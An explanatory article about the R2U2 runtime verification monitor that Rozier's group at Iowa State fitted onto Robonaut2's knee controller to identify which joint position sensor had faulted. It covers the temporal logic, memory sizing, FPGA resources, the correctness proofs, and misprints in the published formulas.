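# Runtime fault monitoring on NASA's Robonaut2: the work of Kristin Yvonne Rozier's group

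## Why did Robonaut2's knee joint mistake a sensor fault for a dangerous force?

Robonaut2 (R2) is a humanoid robot that NASA developed with General Motors to work beside astronauts, and it was aboard the International Space Station from 2011 to 2018. The robot measures the force on each leg joint by comparing two position sensors. Occasionally, one of the knee's sensors gave a badly wrong reading at startup. The safety checks then registered an enormous force where none existed, and the robot stopped until an operator on the ground found the cause.

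Brian Kempa, Pei Zhang, Phillip Jones, Joseph Zambreno and Kristin Yvonne Rozier, all of Iowa State University, built a monitor that immediately identifies the faulty sensor. They described it in 2020 in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*. The monitor is a redesigned version of R2U2, a tool that Rozier and colleagues develop. Rozier heads the university's Laboratory for Temporal Logic and previously spent 14 years as a NASA research scientist, according to Iowa State University's *Kristin Yvonne Rozier* page.

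### The robot and its travels

The project began in 2007. NASA and General Motors both wanted a machine that could use people's tools and safely share their workspace, according to *Robonaut's Return to ISS* (2019), a slide presentation by Jonathan Rogers, then Robonaut's deputy project manager. NASA planned for the robot to eventually work outside the station. In *Robonaut 2 on the International Space Station*, Ahlstrom, Diftler and colleagues expected it to set up and clear away spacewalk work sites, which could save up to 90 minutes at either end of a task.

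The space shuttle Discovery carried Robonaut2's torso, head and arms to the International Space Station in 2011. Fixed to a post, the robot flipped switches and turned knobs on a practice board. It also held an airflow meter steady in front of the station's vents, a job that astronauts found tedious. Robonaut2 was meant to work outside the station too, but "we never met that goal," Kimberly Hambuchen of Johnson Space Center told NASA Spinoff.

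The robot got its legs in 2014. Each is four feet long, with seven joints and a clamp at the end for gripping handrails. The sensors passed their first checks after the installation, but the robot's computers stopped responding during a software upgrade. Rebooting brought them back for shorter and shorter periods, until they would not start at all. Six crew members spent ten sessions on the problem. According to Rogers, the cause was a missing return wire in the computers' power supply, which sent current back along a path too thin for it until a connector in the backpack overheated and failed. The wire had been missing since the robot was only a torso, but its slower processors had drawn too little power to expose the flaw.

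The crew packed the robot in February 2018, and it reached its laboratory in Houston that May. The project team repaired it and aimed to relaunch it in October 2019. Smithsonian curator Jennifer Levasseur told Pearlman (2024), in *NASA's Robonaut-2 reunited with its ride into space at Smithsonian*, that other cargo, including a new toilet, took priority and NASA eventually gave up on sending the robot back. Since October 2024 it has stood near the shuttle that launched it, in the National Air and Space Museum's Steven F. Udvar-Hazy Center in Virginia, on loan from NASA. Smithsonian magazine's *A Robot Just Might Be an Astronaut’s Best Friend* (2025) calls it retired.

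In 2020, Kempa and colleagues described the robot as still aboard the station, but it had been in Houston for about two years. The knee fault is unrelated to the power fault that brought the robot home, and Rogers's slides do not mention the knee. Kempa and colleagues call the knee fault sporadic but don't say how many times it occurred.

### A joint that measures force with a spring

Robonaut2's joints are series elastic actuators, which drive the limb through a spring as well as gears. Most motorised joints use only rigid gears. In Robonaut2, the motor turns a gear train, which turns one side of a flat torsion spring, and the other side of the spring turns the limb. The leg gears have a ratio of 160 to 1, so a full turn of the motor moves the limb by 2.25 degrees.

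The spring softens shocks, and it also makes the joint into a force gauge. If nothing resists the limb, both sides of the spring turn together. If the limb meets a handrail or an astronaut's shoulder, the motor side keeps turning while the limb side lags, and the spring twists. An absolute position sensor (APS) reads the angle on each side. Call the one on the motor side APS1 and the one on the limb side APS2. The torque, or turning force, is then

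torque = k × (APS1 − APS2),

where k is the stiffness of the spring. An article in Tech Briefs on the robot's arm joints, from which NASA developed the leg joints, describes this method as potentially more robust than the usual strain gauges. It does depend on the two sensors agreeing about where zero is. NASA's *Advanced Humanoid Robotic Arm Technologies* mentions a patented technique for calibrating them.

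The joint has a third source of position, an encoder that counts the motor's rotation. An APS gives the actual angle as soon as it has power, but the encoder starts from zero every time it powers on, wherever the limb is. To make the count comparable with the other two readings, software has to scale it to account for the gears and add the joint's starting angle.

If the torque figure for a joint passes a limit, the robot cuts power to its motors for safety. Ahlstrom and colleagues describe this as a feature the crew can use deliberately. An astronaut who needs to get past the robot in an emergency can bump it to cut the power, then push the legs aside by hand. Partly for this reason, the leg joints have no brakes, but their gears offer enough resistance to keep an unpowered leg roughly where it stopped.

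This was one of several protections. On the torso, force sensors in the shoulders guarded against accidental contact independently of the joint sensors, and NASA tested that either set would still work if the other failed. The legs added load cells near the clamps and a limit on the robot's total momentum. The processors that run these checks sit in the robot's chest and work without a link to any outside computer, so the robot could always stop itself.

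### What a wrong start-up reading does

Kempa and colleagues report that an APS sporadically initialised with an error of about 2.1 radians, or 120 degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that the knee is parked at 0.5 radians with nothing pressing on it.

| State of the sensors | APS1 (motor side) | APS2 (limb side) | APS1 − APS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| APS1 starts 2.1 too high | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
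| APS2 starts 2.1 too low | 0.5 | −1.6 | 2.1 |

In both faulty cases, the formula gives a torque of 2.1 × k on a joint that carries no load. The safety stop then cuts the power, as designed.

The knee's spring cannot twist by 120 degrees, although the knee itself can bend that far because the legs' bending joints have a range of 160 degrees. Kempa and colleagues put the implied twist well beyond the joint's physical hard stop, but the control system had no rule for discarding impossible values and treated it like any other heavy load.

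The table also shows why the torque figure can't identify the faulty sensor. The figure depends only on the difference between the two readings, which is the same whichever sensor is wrong. The encoder can't identify it straight away either, because it is designed to read zero at start-up, as it does in all three rows. The software can use the encoder to check the other two sensors only if it already knows the angle from which the count began.

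### Waiting for Houston

Once the joint stopped, it stayed stopped until a ground controller worked out the cause and chose a remedy. Kempa (2019), in a thesis supervised by Rozier, *Embedding runtime verification post-deployment for real-time health management of safety-critical systems*, explains that this is a problem because operators' time is scarce and expensive, and an idle robot in a cramped module is in everybody's way.

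Letting the robot clear the alarm and carry on could be risky. The 2020 paper warns that the wrong corrective action could be disastrous. It doesn't explain how, but the joint's mechanism suggests at least two ways. One is that the robot could dismiss a real load as a sensor error. The motor would then come back on and push against whatever was causing the load, perhaps a person or a handrail. The station's handrails have load limits that the robot must not exceed.

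The other is to notice correctly that a sensor has failed and blame the wrong one. Take the second row of the table, where APS1 reads 2.6 and APS2 reads 0.5. If the software "corrects" APS2 by adding 2.1, the two sensors agree, the computed torque falls to zero and the alarm clears. Everything looks healthy, and the controller now places the knee 120 degrees from where it really is. I̶n̶ ̶t̶h̶a̶t̶ 

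state, the next command to move the leg would start from a false position.

### False alarms before the legs

Robonaut2 had trouble with needless stops before the knee fault. Among the lessons from the years when the robot was only a torso, Rogers lists frequent false alarms and safety limits that were hard to change because NASA's Safety Review Panel had to approve each change. The checks also pushed the processors to their limits. Rogers defends the caution as the right way to begin, since this was the first robot to operate without a cage inside a space vehicle, but concludes that it held back performance. The slides do not give the causes of the false alarms, so they are not evidence that the arms already had the start-up fault.

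For the version with legs, the team removed checks it judged unnecessary, refined the limits and added a short pause before a fault cut the motor power. Such a pause filters out a momentary spike, but it would do little about an APS that has started up wrong, because the error is still there when the pause ends.

Raising the torque limit would not have worked either. No real load can twist the spring by 2.1 radians, so a limit high enough to tolerate the fault would never trip in an actual collision. Any change to the robot's code also required a full round of safety tests and a discussion with the panel.

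### Checking the robot while it runs

The Iowa State group turned to runtime verification, which checks a system's behaviour against a formal specification while the system operates. A formal specification is a statement of what should or should not happen, written in a language precise enough for a machine to evaluate. In *Evaluation & Comparison of RV Tools for Hardware & CPS*, Rozier calls this kind of checking online verification to distinguish it from offline verification.

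Formal specifications have a more familiar use at design time, when engineers build a mathematical model of a system and prove that no behaviour the model allows can break the specification. Such a proof covers every possible run of the model, whereas a runtime check covers only the current run of the system. But the proof's value depends on how accurate the model is. A proof that the knee's motor loses power whenever the computed torque passes the limit would have held throughout the fault, because the joint did exactly that. The model's mistake would have been to assume that the computed torque reflected a real one. Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, also argue for runtime checks on practical grounds, since exhaustively verifying every subsystem of a complex machine is infeasible.

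A threshold alarm also works at runtime, and the existing torque stop is one. It compares a number with a limit and ignores earlier readings. A second threshold could have detected the sensor fault with a single comparison, because if the implied twist is greater than the spring allows, some sensor must be wrong. But that comparison would not identify which sensor, and until someone knows that, the joint has no trustworthy measure of torque and no safe way to move.

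Kempa and colleagues use the term "fault disambiguation" for telling apart faults that produce the same symptom. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues make the general point in *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations* that recovering from a violation depends on identifying its cause. In the knee, much of the evidence is in the order of events. A parked limb does not move, so if one sensor's reading suddenly jumps while the other's stays constant, the sensor that jumped is probably faulty. Unlike a single comparison, a temporal logic specification can describe that sequence.

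The readings needed for such a specification all pass through one chip beside the knee, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). Engineers configure an FPGA's circuits after it is manufactured, whereas an ordinary processor runs software on fixed circuits. This makes the FPGA fast and predictable enough to sit between a motor and its sensors. The knee's FPGA already held the circuits that control the joint, so the monitor would have to fit in the remaining space.

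## How did the monitor fit on the joint's existing chip?

Kempa and colleagues planned the monitor for a robot in orbit, where they could not add hardware to run it. The Robonaut2 team asked them to put it on the FPGA that controls the joint. There it can read the joint's sensors directly and adds little traffic to the robot's control bus. The monitor would not change the joint's control algorithms, which run on a separate microcontroller, so that code would keep its flight certification.

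The monitor could not slow the joint controller either. On an FPGA, the monitor and the controller can run in parallel as separate circuits, whereas a monitoring program on an ordinary processor competes with other programs for time.

Operators also had to be able to replace the formulas from the ground, because equipment on the station often changes purpose and the first description of a fault may be wrong. If each formula were wired into the chip, engineers would have to generate a new circuit (resynthesis) and certify it for every correction. The team wanted to build the monitor once and then send it only new formulas.

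### The tools that already existed

Robonaut2 runs the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which programs exchange messages. Two monitoring tools for ROS, ROSRV and DeRoS, generate extra programs that check those messages. These programs can read only what the joint publishes as messages, and they use significant processing time. EgMon, which other researchers had tried on an autonomous vehicle, monitors a vehicle's data bus without altering certified components. But it is also software, and Kempa and colleagues considered its false-alarm rate unacceptable.

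RVS, a recent hardware monitoring tool, can monitor only the internal behaviour of an operating system's kernel, and changing what it checks requires resynthesizing the hardware.

R2U2 came closest. Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann introduced it in 2014, and its early uses were on unmanned aircraft. The name stands for Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit, which means roughly that the tool should express useful requirements on many platforms, report results promptly and leave the monitored system undisturbed. R2U2 can run on an FPGA. Rozier and Schumann explain that it treats formulas as data, so an operator can change one by sending the chip a new binary file.

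In a trial, however, even the smallest configuration of R2U2 was too large for the space left on the knee's FPGA. Kempa and colleagues do not report by how much. They kept the overall design and rewrote its core algorithms.

### A language with finite intervals

R2U2's formulas are in Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic (MLTL). Time in MLTL is a series of numbered steps, and every statement about the future has an interval [a, b] with a whole number at each end. Both ends count from the step at which the formula is evaluated. MLTL has the usual "not", "and" and "or", plus operators for time:

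- "Always[a, b] p", written □[a, b] p, is true at step i if p is true at every step from i + a to i + b.
- "Eventually[a, b] p", written ◇[a, b] p, is true at step i if p is true at one or more of those steps.
- "p until[a, b] q", written p U[a, b] q, is true at step i if q is true at some step j in that range and p is true at every step from i + a to j − 1.

If q is already true at step i + a, the "until" formula is true whatever the value of p.

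Because MLTL's intervals are finite, a monitor can decide every formula within a number of steps that engineers can calculate beforehand. In ordinary temporal logic, "always p" covers the whole future, so a monitor can never confirm it.

### From sensor values to verdicts

The logic works on true-or-false statements, whereas the joint's sensors produce numbers. R2U2 therefore starts with small circuits called atomic checkers. Each multiplies two inputs by constants, adds the results and compares the sum with a third constant:

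n₁ × input₁ + n₂ × input₂ > n₃ (or <, ≥, ≤, =, ≠)

For example, a checker with n₁ = 1 and n₂ = −1 can test whether one position sensor reads more than 1 radian above the other. The result is an atomic proposition, which is either true or false at each timestep. Operators can change the constants and the comparison while the monitor is running.

Next, R2U2 breaks the formula into a tree. The atomic propositions are the leaves, and each operator above them has an observer, the part of the monitor that evaluates it. An observer reads the outputs of the observers below it and passes its own output up. R2U2 can also feed the results into a Bayesian network, which estimates how likely each possible cause of a problem is, but the Robonaut2 version omits this layer.

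Each observer outputs verdicts, which are truth values with a timestep. A verdict covers every step since the previous one. For example, "always[0, 3] a" is true at a given step if a holds at that step and the next three. If a is true at steps 0 to 3 and false at step 4, the observer outputs true with timestep 0, then false with timestep 4. The second verdict covers steps 1 to 4.

| Current step | a | Verdict | Meaning |
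|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | none yet | |
| 1 | true | none yet | |
| 2 | true | none yet | |
| 3 | true | (true, 0) | The formula is true at step 0 |
| 4 | false | (false, 4) | The formula is false at steps 1 to 4 |

The observer cannot output "true" for step 0 until step 3, because a could still become false before then. One false reading is enough for a "false" verdict. Step 4 falls inside the four-step windows that begin at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a false reading at step 4 makes the verdict "false" for all four.

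R2U2 also merges successive verdicts that have the same truth value, so a run of them takes up one slot however long it lasts. Suppose an observer has stored (true, 10) and (false, 15), meaning its formula was false from step 11 to step 15. If the next verdict is (false, 16), the monitor overwrites the 15 with 16 and uses no extra memory.

### How much memory does a formula need?

An observer with two inputs, such as "and", may receive one input immediately and the other several steps later, so the monitor has to store the early verdicts until the matching verdicts arrive.

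Kempa and colleagues store them in shared connection queues. Each queue is a circular buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new entries eventually overwrite the oldest. One observer writes to it, and one or more read from it. Every reader has its own pointer and tracks the earliest timestep it still needs, so it can skip older entries. Rozier and Schumann outlined such queues in 2017. The 2020 paper gives the procedures for reading and writing, and rebuilds the observers around the queues, replacing two "always" observers, which handled different kinds of interval, with one.

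A queue must be long enough that nothing is overwritten before it is read. Its length depends on delay, the number of steps between the arrival of an input and the verdict for that step. The compiler calculates the shortest and longest possible delays from the leaves upwards:

| Formula | Shortest delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic proposition | 0 | 0 |
| not p | same as p | same as p |
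| p and q; p or q | smaller of the two shortest delays | larger of the two longest delays |
| always[a, b] p; eventually[a, b] p | shortest delay of p, plus a | longest delay of p, plus b |
| p until[a, b] q | smaller of the two shortest delays, plus a | larger of the two longest delays, plus b |

For "always[0, 3] a", the delay ranges from 0 to 3 steps. In the worked example, the verdict for step 0 arrives three steps late, and the verdict for step 4 arrives with no delay.

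The number of slots in an observer's queue is then

slots = max(L − S, 0) + 1,

where S is the observer's own shortest delay and L is the longest delay of its siblings, the other observers that feed the same parent. An observer with no siblings gets one slot.

Kempa and colleagues illustrate their method with this formula:

(not always[0, 3] a) until[0, 5] (always[0, 3] a)

The "always" on the right needs 3 − 0 + 1 = 4 slots, because the longest delay of its sibling, the "not", is 3 and the shortest delay of the "always" is 0. The slots can hold its verdicts for the current step and the three before it, in case the "not" is three steps behind.

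The rule gives a safe upper limit, which may be more than the monitor needs. In this formula, both sides depend on the same test of a and always finish together, so the monitor never fills the four slots. But engineers can work out the limit before loading the formula, so they can reserve memory knowing it will be enough.

### Computing repeated parts once

The example contains "always[0, 3] a" twice. A straightforward translation builds two identical observers, each with its own copy of a. Compilers for ordinary programs avoid this waste through common subexpression elimination, which computes a repeated part once and shares the result. The 2014 version of R2U2 could not do this, but shared connection queues make it possible because several observers can read from the same queue.

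R2U2's compiler works up from the leaves and gives each branch a label that describes its contents in full. If a label has already appeared, the compiler deletes the new branch and connects its parent to the earlier one. In the example, this reduces six observers to four. Memory falls by a smaller proportion, from 12 slots to 10 under the sizing rule, because the deleted branch had only two slots and the remaining "always" still needs its four.

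Kempa and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they compiled 10,000 random formulas from an existing benchmark with and without sharing.

| Total for 10,000 formulas | Without sharing | With sharing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers | 788,095 | 574,822 | −27.06% |
| Queue slots | 42,300,361 | 40,491,507 | −4.28% |
| Compile time (seconds of processor time) | 57.66 | 63.57 | +10.25% |

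Only 30 formulas did not improve. The extra compile time does not slow the robot, because another computer compiles each formula before anyone loads it. Having fewer observers matters more, because it reduces the monitor's work at every timestep roughly in proportion.

Kempa and colleagues expected specifications written by engineers to contain more repetition than random formulas. The final set of formulas for the knee supports this, since sharing cut the number of instructions by about a third. They also suspected that the benchmark's long intervals had limited the memory savings, but did not test this.

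### What the monitor used on the chip

An FPGA's basic units of logic are lookup tables, and its units of memory are block RAMs. The monitor used a much larger share of the memory than of the logic.

| Resource on the knee's FPGA | Before | With R2U2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 51.2% | 79.81% |
| Block RAMs | 2 of 32 | 27 of 32 |

The monitor took 25 of the 30 free block RAMs, or 83%, compared with about 59% of the free lookup tables.

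Because its formulas can be replaced, R2U2 needs more storage than a circuit built for a single formula. It is closer to a small processor, with a general circuit that reads instructions from memory and carries them out. It has to reserve memory for the instructions, the observers' variables and the queues before anyone knows which formulas it will run. Operators can then load any formula that fits in the reserved space, but a larger one would require resynthesis.

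The designers therefore followed the advice of experts and the robot's operators in setting a maximum queue depth of 20 and giving each timestamp 16 bits, enough to count 65,536 steps. Longer timestamps need more logic to add and compare them, so the number of lookup tables grows linearly with timestamp length. Memory use rises in jumps because block RAMs come in fixed widths, and one extra bit can require more of them. The same monitor could have quite different limits on another FPGA with equal free space, because lookup tables and block RAMs differ between chips.

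Kempa and colleagues give no side-by-side measurement of the old and new versions on this chip, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the fit. Their worst-case memory limit is the same as in 2014:

(2 + ⌈log₂ n⌉) × 2 × m × p bits,

where n is the current timestep, m is the number of operators with two inputs, and p is the longest delay along any one chain of observers. The brackets mean rounding up. The worst-case limit on running time did not change either. In the worst case a formula has no repeated parts, so there is nothing to share, and the new queues take as much space as the old ones. The savings from sharing come from the repetition in actual formulas.

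### The proofs and a faulty queue

A monitor that gives wrong verdicts could cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so the 2020 paper includes proofs that the observers for "not", "and", "always" and "until" follow the definitions of MLTL. For "always", the proof shows that the observer outputs "true" only after the input has stayed true for the whole interval. For "until", the paper compares the new observer with the 2014 version, which already had a proof, and argues that the two can never give conflicting verdicts. This argument depends on the new observer always producing a verdict eventually, but does not show that it does.

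The authors' posted copy gives the procedure for "always" twice, and the two listings differ. The appendix listing outputs "false" when a true input arrives before the interval has ended. In the worked example above, the observer would then report at step 0 that the formula was false, although it turns out to be true. The listing in the main text outputs "false" only when the input is false, which matches the definition, so the appendix version is probably a misprint.

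The queues had a more serious problem. The proofs about observers assumed that reading and writing worked correctly, but the 2020 paper did not prove that they did. In 2025, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier reported several errors in the read and write procedures in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*. One was that the published procedure treated a queue as empty whenever the read and write pointers were at the same slot. In a queue with one slot they always are, so the reader would never receive anything. The sizing rule gives one slot to every observer without siblings, including observer a in the example.

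Later releases fixed some of the errors, but version 3.0, from 2023, still had to add three slots in the sizing formula instead of the one the theory required, and the extra space hid the remaining fault. Aurandt and colleagues do not say whether the circuit in the knee was affected. The circuit produced verdicts, so either it differed from the published procedure or its queues had spare slots.

### The 2025 version in Rust

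Aurandt and colleagues fixed the queue procedures and proved that these procedures and every operator the new version evaluates directly are correct. They also translated R2U2's software version from C into Rust, a language whose safe subset prevents common memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array. Their version needs no operating system, so it can run on very small computers.

They also made the monitor more efficient. The older version had no observer for "or" and needed four instructions to build it from "not" and "and". The new version needs one. It also produces some verdicts on "p until q" sooner. If q is true at the start of the interval, the value of p doesn't matter, but the 2020 observer needed both inputs before giving a verdict. Each temporal instruction shrank from 28 bytes to 16.

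Aurandt and colleagues compared the result with version 3.0 on four sets of formulas, two of them from a small satellite and a sounding rocket. Delays fell by a factor of 1.5 to 10.5, depending on the set, and queue memory by a factor of 1.5 to 3. On a microcontroller with 48 kilobytes of working memory, the average delay was about 2.5 to 8 milliseconds.

Programmers can make mistakes when they turn a proven procedure into code, so Aurandt and colleagues checked the code itself with Verus, a tool that uses an automated solver to check Rust programs against contracts. A contract states what must be true before a piece of code runs and what the code guarantees afterwards. The team wrote 487 lines of contracts covering 25 operators. Verus found several places where arithmetic on sensor values could produce a result outside the range the program can store. By default, Rust's release builds let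 such a result wrap around, so a very large value can become a very small one. The new version keeps the result at the limit and sets a warning flag.

Verus did not check the compiler that translates formulas into instructions, and it could not handle floating-point (decimal) numbers or modulo operations, which give the remainder after division. The queues use modulo to return from their last slot to their first, so that step depends on the handwritten proofs and on testing. The code checks also apply only to the Rust software, not to the monitor in Robonaut2's knee, which is a circuit.

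## How do the formulas identify the faulty sensor?

The monitor has to determine whether APS1 is faulty, APS2 is faulty, or both are working. Kempa and colleagues left out the possibility that both fail together. They also wanted no false reports, since "correcting" a healthy sensor would create the kind of error the monitor is meant to catch.

Rozier's group wrote two versions of the formulas. The first used the encoder to decide which absolute position sensor (APS) was right. Recordings from a robot on the ground then showed that the encoder's reading also goes wrong when an APS fails, so the second version uses the encoder only to mark when the fault occurs.

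### From raw readings to true or false

The encoder's output is a 19-bit number, in which the top bit is an error flag and the other 18 hold the count. To convert the count into an angle, an atomic checker takes this number as its first input and the constant 1 as its second, so its weighted sum becomes

angle = n₁ × count + n₂ × 1,

where n₁ is the scale and n₂ is the offset. It then compares the angle with n₃. For example, if each count were worth 0.0001 radians and the knee had started at −1.5 radians, a count of 5,000 would mean an angle of −1.0.

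The scale stays the same, but the monitor needs a new offset after every start-up because the count restarts from zero. Kempa and colleagues do not explain where the offset comes from, but its source can affect which sensor looks faulty. Suppose the knee is at 0.5 radians and APS1 wrongly reads 2.6. If software set the offset to match APS1, the encoder would also read 2.6, and the healthy APS2 would look like the faulty sensor.

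### Letting the encoder decide

The team had little debugging data because the robot was in orbit. While waiting for a recording of the fault, they worked from a plain-language description by the robot's engineers: if the two APSs differ by more than 1 radian, the one that disagrees with the encoder by more than 0.01 radians is at fault.

A real load should never produce a difference of 1 radian. The patent *Rotary series elastic actuator* (Ihrke, Mehling and colleagues, 2012) describes a hard stop that limits the spring's twist in the robot's arm joints to 5 degrees, or about 0.09 radians. The knee's limit may be different, but there is plenty of room between it and the fault's shift of about 2.1 radians.

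The encoder was a reasonable choice for identifying the faulty sensor because it is a separate device that measures almost the same thing as APS1. Diftler, Radford and colleagues explain in *Robonaut 2* that, in the arm joints, the encoder gives a second reading of the motor side of the spring if one ignores the gear dynamics.

The first version uses three true-or-false statements:

- "Gap" is true if APS1 and APS2 differ by more than 1 radian.
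- "Agree" is true if APS2 is within 0.01 radians of the encoder.
- "Mismatch" is true if the encoder and APS1 disagree. Robonaut2 already produced this signal, which saved the monitor an atomic checker.

The formulas that match the engineers' description are:

- APS1 is faulty: mismatch ∧ □[0, 3] agree
- APS2 is faulty: (□[0, 3] gap) ∧ ¬mismatch

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The printed formulas differ from these in two places, which look like misprints.

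The interval [0, 3] makes the monitor wait for four consecutive readings, so a momentary spike does not count as a fault. The team said it wanted at least three timesteps. "Mismatch" has no such interval, so the monitor tests it only at the first step. The APS1 formula omits the 1-radian test, so the size of error at which the monitor identifies APS1 as faulty depends on the limit built into the robot's mismatch signal. Kempa and colleagues do not give that limit.

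Both formulas rely on voting. The team assumed that an APS is correct if it agrees with the encoder, and that if two of the three position sources agree, the third is wrong.

A load on the joint could prevent the vote from identifying the faulty sensor. APS2 is on the far side of the spring from the encoder, so their readings should differ whenever the spring twists. A twist of 0.09 radians is nine times the largest difference that the formulas count as agreement. If APS1 failed while the knee carried such a load, the healthy APS2 would disagree with the encoder, and the formula would not identify APS1. The fault occurs only when the robot arms a parked joint. In orbit a parked knee may carry almost no load, but on Earth the weight of the limb can twist the spring.

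### What the ground robot recorded

After the team wrote these formulas, a Robonaut2 on Earth developed the same fault, and they ran the monitor on its recorded sensor values. At 43 seconds in one trace, an APS reading shifted by more than 2.1 radians, and "Gap" became true, as intended. But the encoder reading also jumped, to about 998 radians, which is nearly 159 full turns, although the joint can't make even one.

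With the encoder at 998 radians, no two sources agreed and the vote had no majority. The formulas would have blamed neither sensor:

- If APS1 was faulty, "mismatch" was true, but APS2 was nowhere near the encoder's reading. "Agree" was false, so the APS1 formula was false.
- If APS2 was faulty, the encoder's jump still made it disagree with the healthy APS1. "Mismatch" was true, so the APS2 formula was false.

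The first version relied on the unstated assumption that the encoder's reading would freeze during a fault. Kempa and colleagues noticed this assumption only when the recording contradicted it. They do not explain why the reading jumps instead.

Another trace records an attempt to recover the joint. After 19 seconds, the three position sources were still too far apart for the robot to release its emergency stop, although the attempt looks successful. The 1-radian test correctly distinguished this failure from an APS fault. The formulas can therefore report no APS fault while the joint is still unfit to move, so a robot could not safely restart based on that result alone.

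### Watching which sensor moves

Under the revised rule, an APS is at fault if it and the encoder both make a sudden, large jump. This rule relies on the assumptions that a large enough jump indicates this fault and that the healthy APS stays still.

An atomic checker uses data from only the current timestep, and the temporal operators can't compare angles. The team therefore divided the sensors' range, from −π to π radians, into six regions of about 1 radian each. Each region has two statements, one that is true when APS1's reading is in the region and one that is true when APS2's is. A large jump in a sensor's reading then changes which statements are true.

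| Region | From (radians) | To (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.14 | −2.09 |
| 2 | −2.09 | −1.05 |
| 3 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 2.09 |
| 6 | 2.09 | 3.14 |

Each region spans 60 degrees, so a faulty sensor that jumps by 120 degrees must leave its region. If the regions were wider than 120 degrees, the sensor could jump and stay in the same region. Regions narrower than 60 degrees would add boundaries for a healthy sensor to cross.

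For APS1 and region n, the formula is

(aₙ ∧ ¬e) ∧ □[1, 2](¬aₙ ∧ e),

where aₙ means "APS1 is in region n" and e means "the encoder reads more than 100 radians". The formula is true if APS1 is in region n while the encoder is in range, and if at both of the next two steps APS1 is outside that region and the encoder is out of range. The APS2 formulas are the same, with bₙ for "APS2 is in region n". Six regions for each of two sensors make 12 formulas.

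Suppose both sensors read −1.5 radians on a parked knee, and APS1 then jumps to 0.6.

| Timestep | Encoder (radians) | APS1 | APS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.5 | −1.5 (region 2) | −1.5 (region 2) |
| 11 | 998 | 0.6 (region 4) | −1.5 (region 2) |
| 12 | 998 | 0.6 (region 4) | −1.5 (region 2) |

The APS1 formula for region 2 is true at step 10 because APS1 was in region 2 with the encoder in range at that step, then outside the region with the encoder out of range at steps 11 and 12. The monitor can report this at step 12, when the interval ends. The APS2 formula for region 2 is false because APS2 stayed in that region. The other ten formulas are false because neither sensor was in their regions at step 10. The monitor therefore identifies only APS1 as faulty.

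When a healthy knee moves, both sensors cross boundaries all the time. None of the formulas becomes true, because the encoder stays in range.

The revision also makes the encoder's offset much less important, because the limit of 100 radians is so far beyond the knee's range that an offset error of 2 or 3 radians would not affect the result.

### Where the revised rule could fail

The monitor could still flag a healthy sensor as faulty if the knee were parked at the edge of a region. Suppose APS2 rests at −1.05 radians, and electrical noise makes its reading switch between regions 2 and 3. If it reads region 3 just before the encoder jumps and region 2 for the next two steps, the monitor will flag APS2 as well as the sensor that failed. If every reading were equally likely to fall on either side, a pattern of this kind would occur in a quarter of faults at that position.

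Such positions should be rare. The arm's sensors have 19 bits, according to Diftler and colleagues, enough to divide a full turn into more than 500,000 steps. If the knee's sensors are similar and their noise covers only a few steps, only a knee parked almost exactly on a boundary would be affected. Kempa and colleagues point out that normal movement across a boundary does not coincide with an encoder error, and that a parked joint does not move during the fault. Neither point addresses noise in a healthy sensor at the moment of a fault, and Kempa and colleagues don't say what the robot should do if the monitor identifies both sensors as faulty.

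In other cases, the monitor would miss the fault:

- The APS jumps but the encoder stays in range. All 12 formulas are false, however large the APS error is.
- The APS and the encoder jump at different timesteps. If the APS moves first, it is already in its new region when the encoder goes out of range. If the encoder moves first, the APS is still in its old region at the next step. The formula is false either way, even if the jumps are only one step apart.
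- The APS is wrong from the monitor's first reading. The formula needs an earlier, correct position for comparison.

The ground trace supports the link between the two jumps, but a plot covering more than a minute can't show whether they happened in the same timestep. A missed fault would leave the joint no worse off than before, because the existing safety stop would still hold it.

### Apparent misprints in the formulas

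Kempa and colleagues posted a peer-reviewed version of their paper that had not yet been copy-edited, and some of its formulas do not match the surrounding text. The differences in the table below look like misprints and are not evidence of errors in the code that ran on the robot.

| Formula | As printed | What the text implies | Result if taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, "agree" | APS2 and the encoder differ by more than 0.01 radians | They differ by no more than 0.01 radians | A disagreement between APS2 and the encoder counts against APS1 |
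| First version, APS2 faulty | Gap, or no mismatch | Gap, and no mismatch | The monitor blames APS2 in normal operation |
| Revised version, regions | Six regions of 0.52 radians, from −π to 0 | Six regions of 1.05 radians, from −π to π | The monitor misses any fault in a sensor that starts above 0 |
| Revised version, APS2 faulty | APS2 starts in a region, then APS1 is outside it | APS2 starts in a region, then APS2 is outside it | The monitor can blame APS2 when APS1 jumps |

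The last error would make the monitor give the wrong results in the worked example. APS2 starts in region 2, and APS1 is outside region 2 after the jump, so the monitor would report both sensors as faulty. If APS2 had jumped instead, APS1 would still be in region 2, and the monitor would report neither as faulty.

R2U2's notation at the time made this sort of slip easy to overlook. Its variables had generic names such as a0 and a1. In *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*, Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier say these names made specifications harder to write, read and validate. They introduced descriptive names in 2022.

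### What the sizes reveal

The revised formulas were much larger, but they also contained more repetition, so sharing saved more.

| | First version, without sharing | With sharing | Revised version, without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 17 | 14 | 154 | 100 |
| Queues | 14 | 11 | 140 | 86 |
| Queue slots | 29 | 26 | 196 | 142 |
| Slots in the longest queue | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

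Sharing also limited how many queues the chip had to be able to address, a capacity that doubles with each extra address bit. The 86 queues needed one more bit than before, for a capacity of 128, whereas 140 queues would have needed two more. Kempa and colleagues give the larger capacity as 512, but doubling 128 gives 256.

Each observer has one queue, so the sizes can be used to check the apparent misprints. A formula in the revised version breaks down into ten observers, so 140 queues correspond to 14 formulas, or seven per sensor. The text describes only six regions, and the reason for the extra formula per sensor is unclear.

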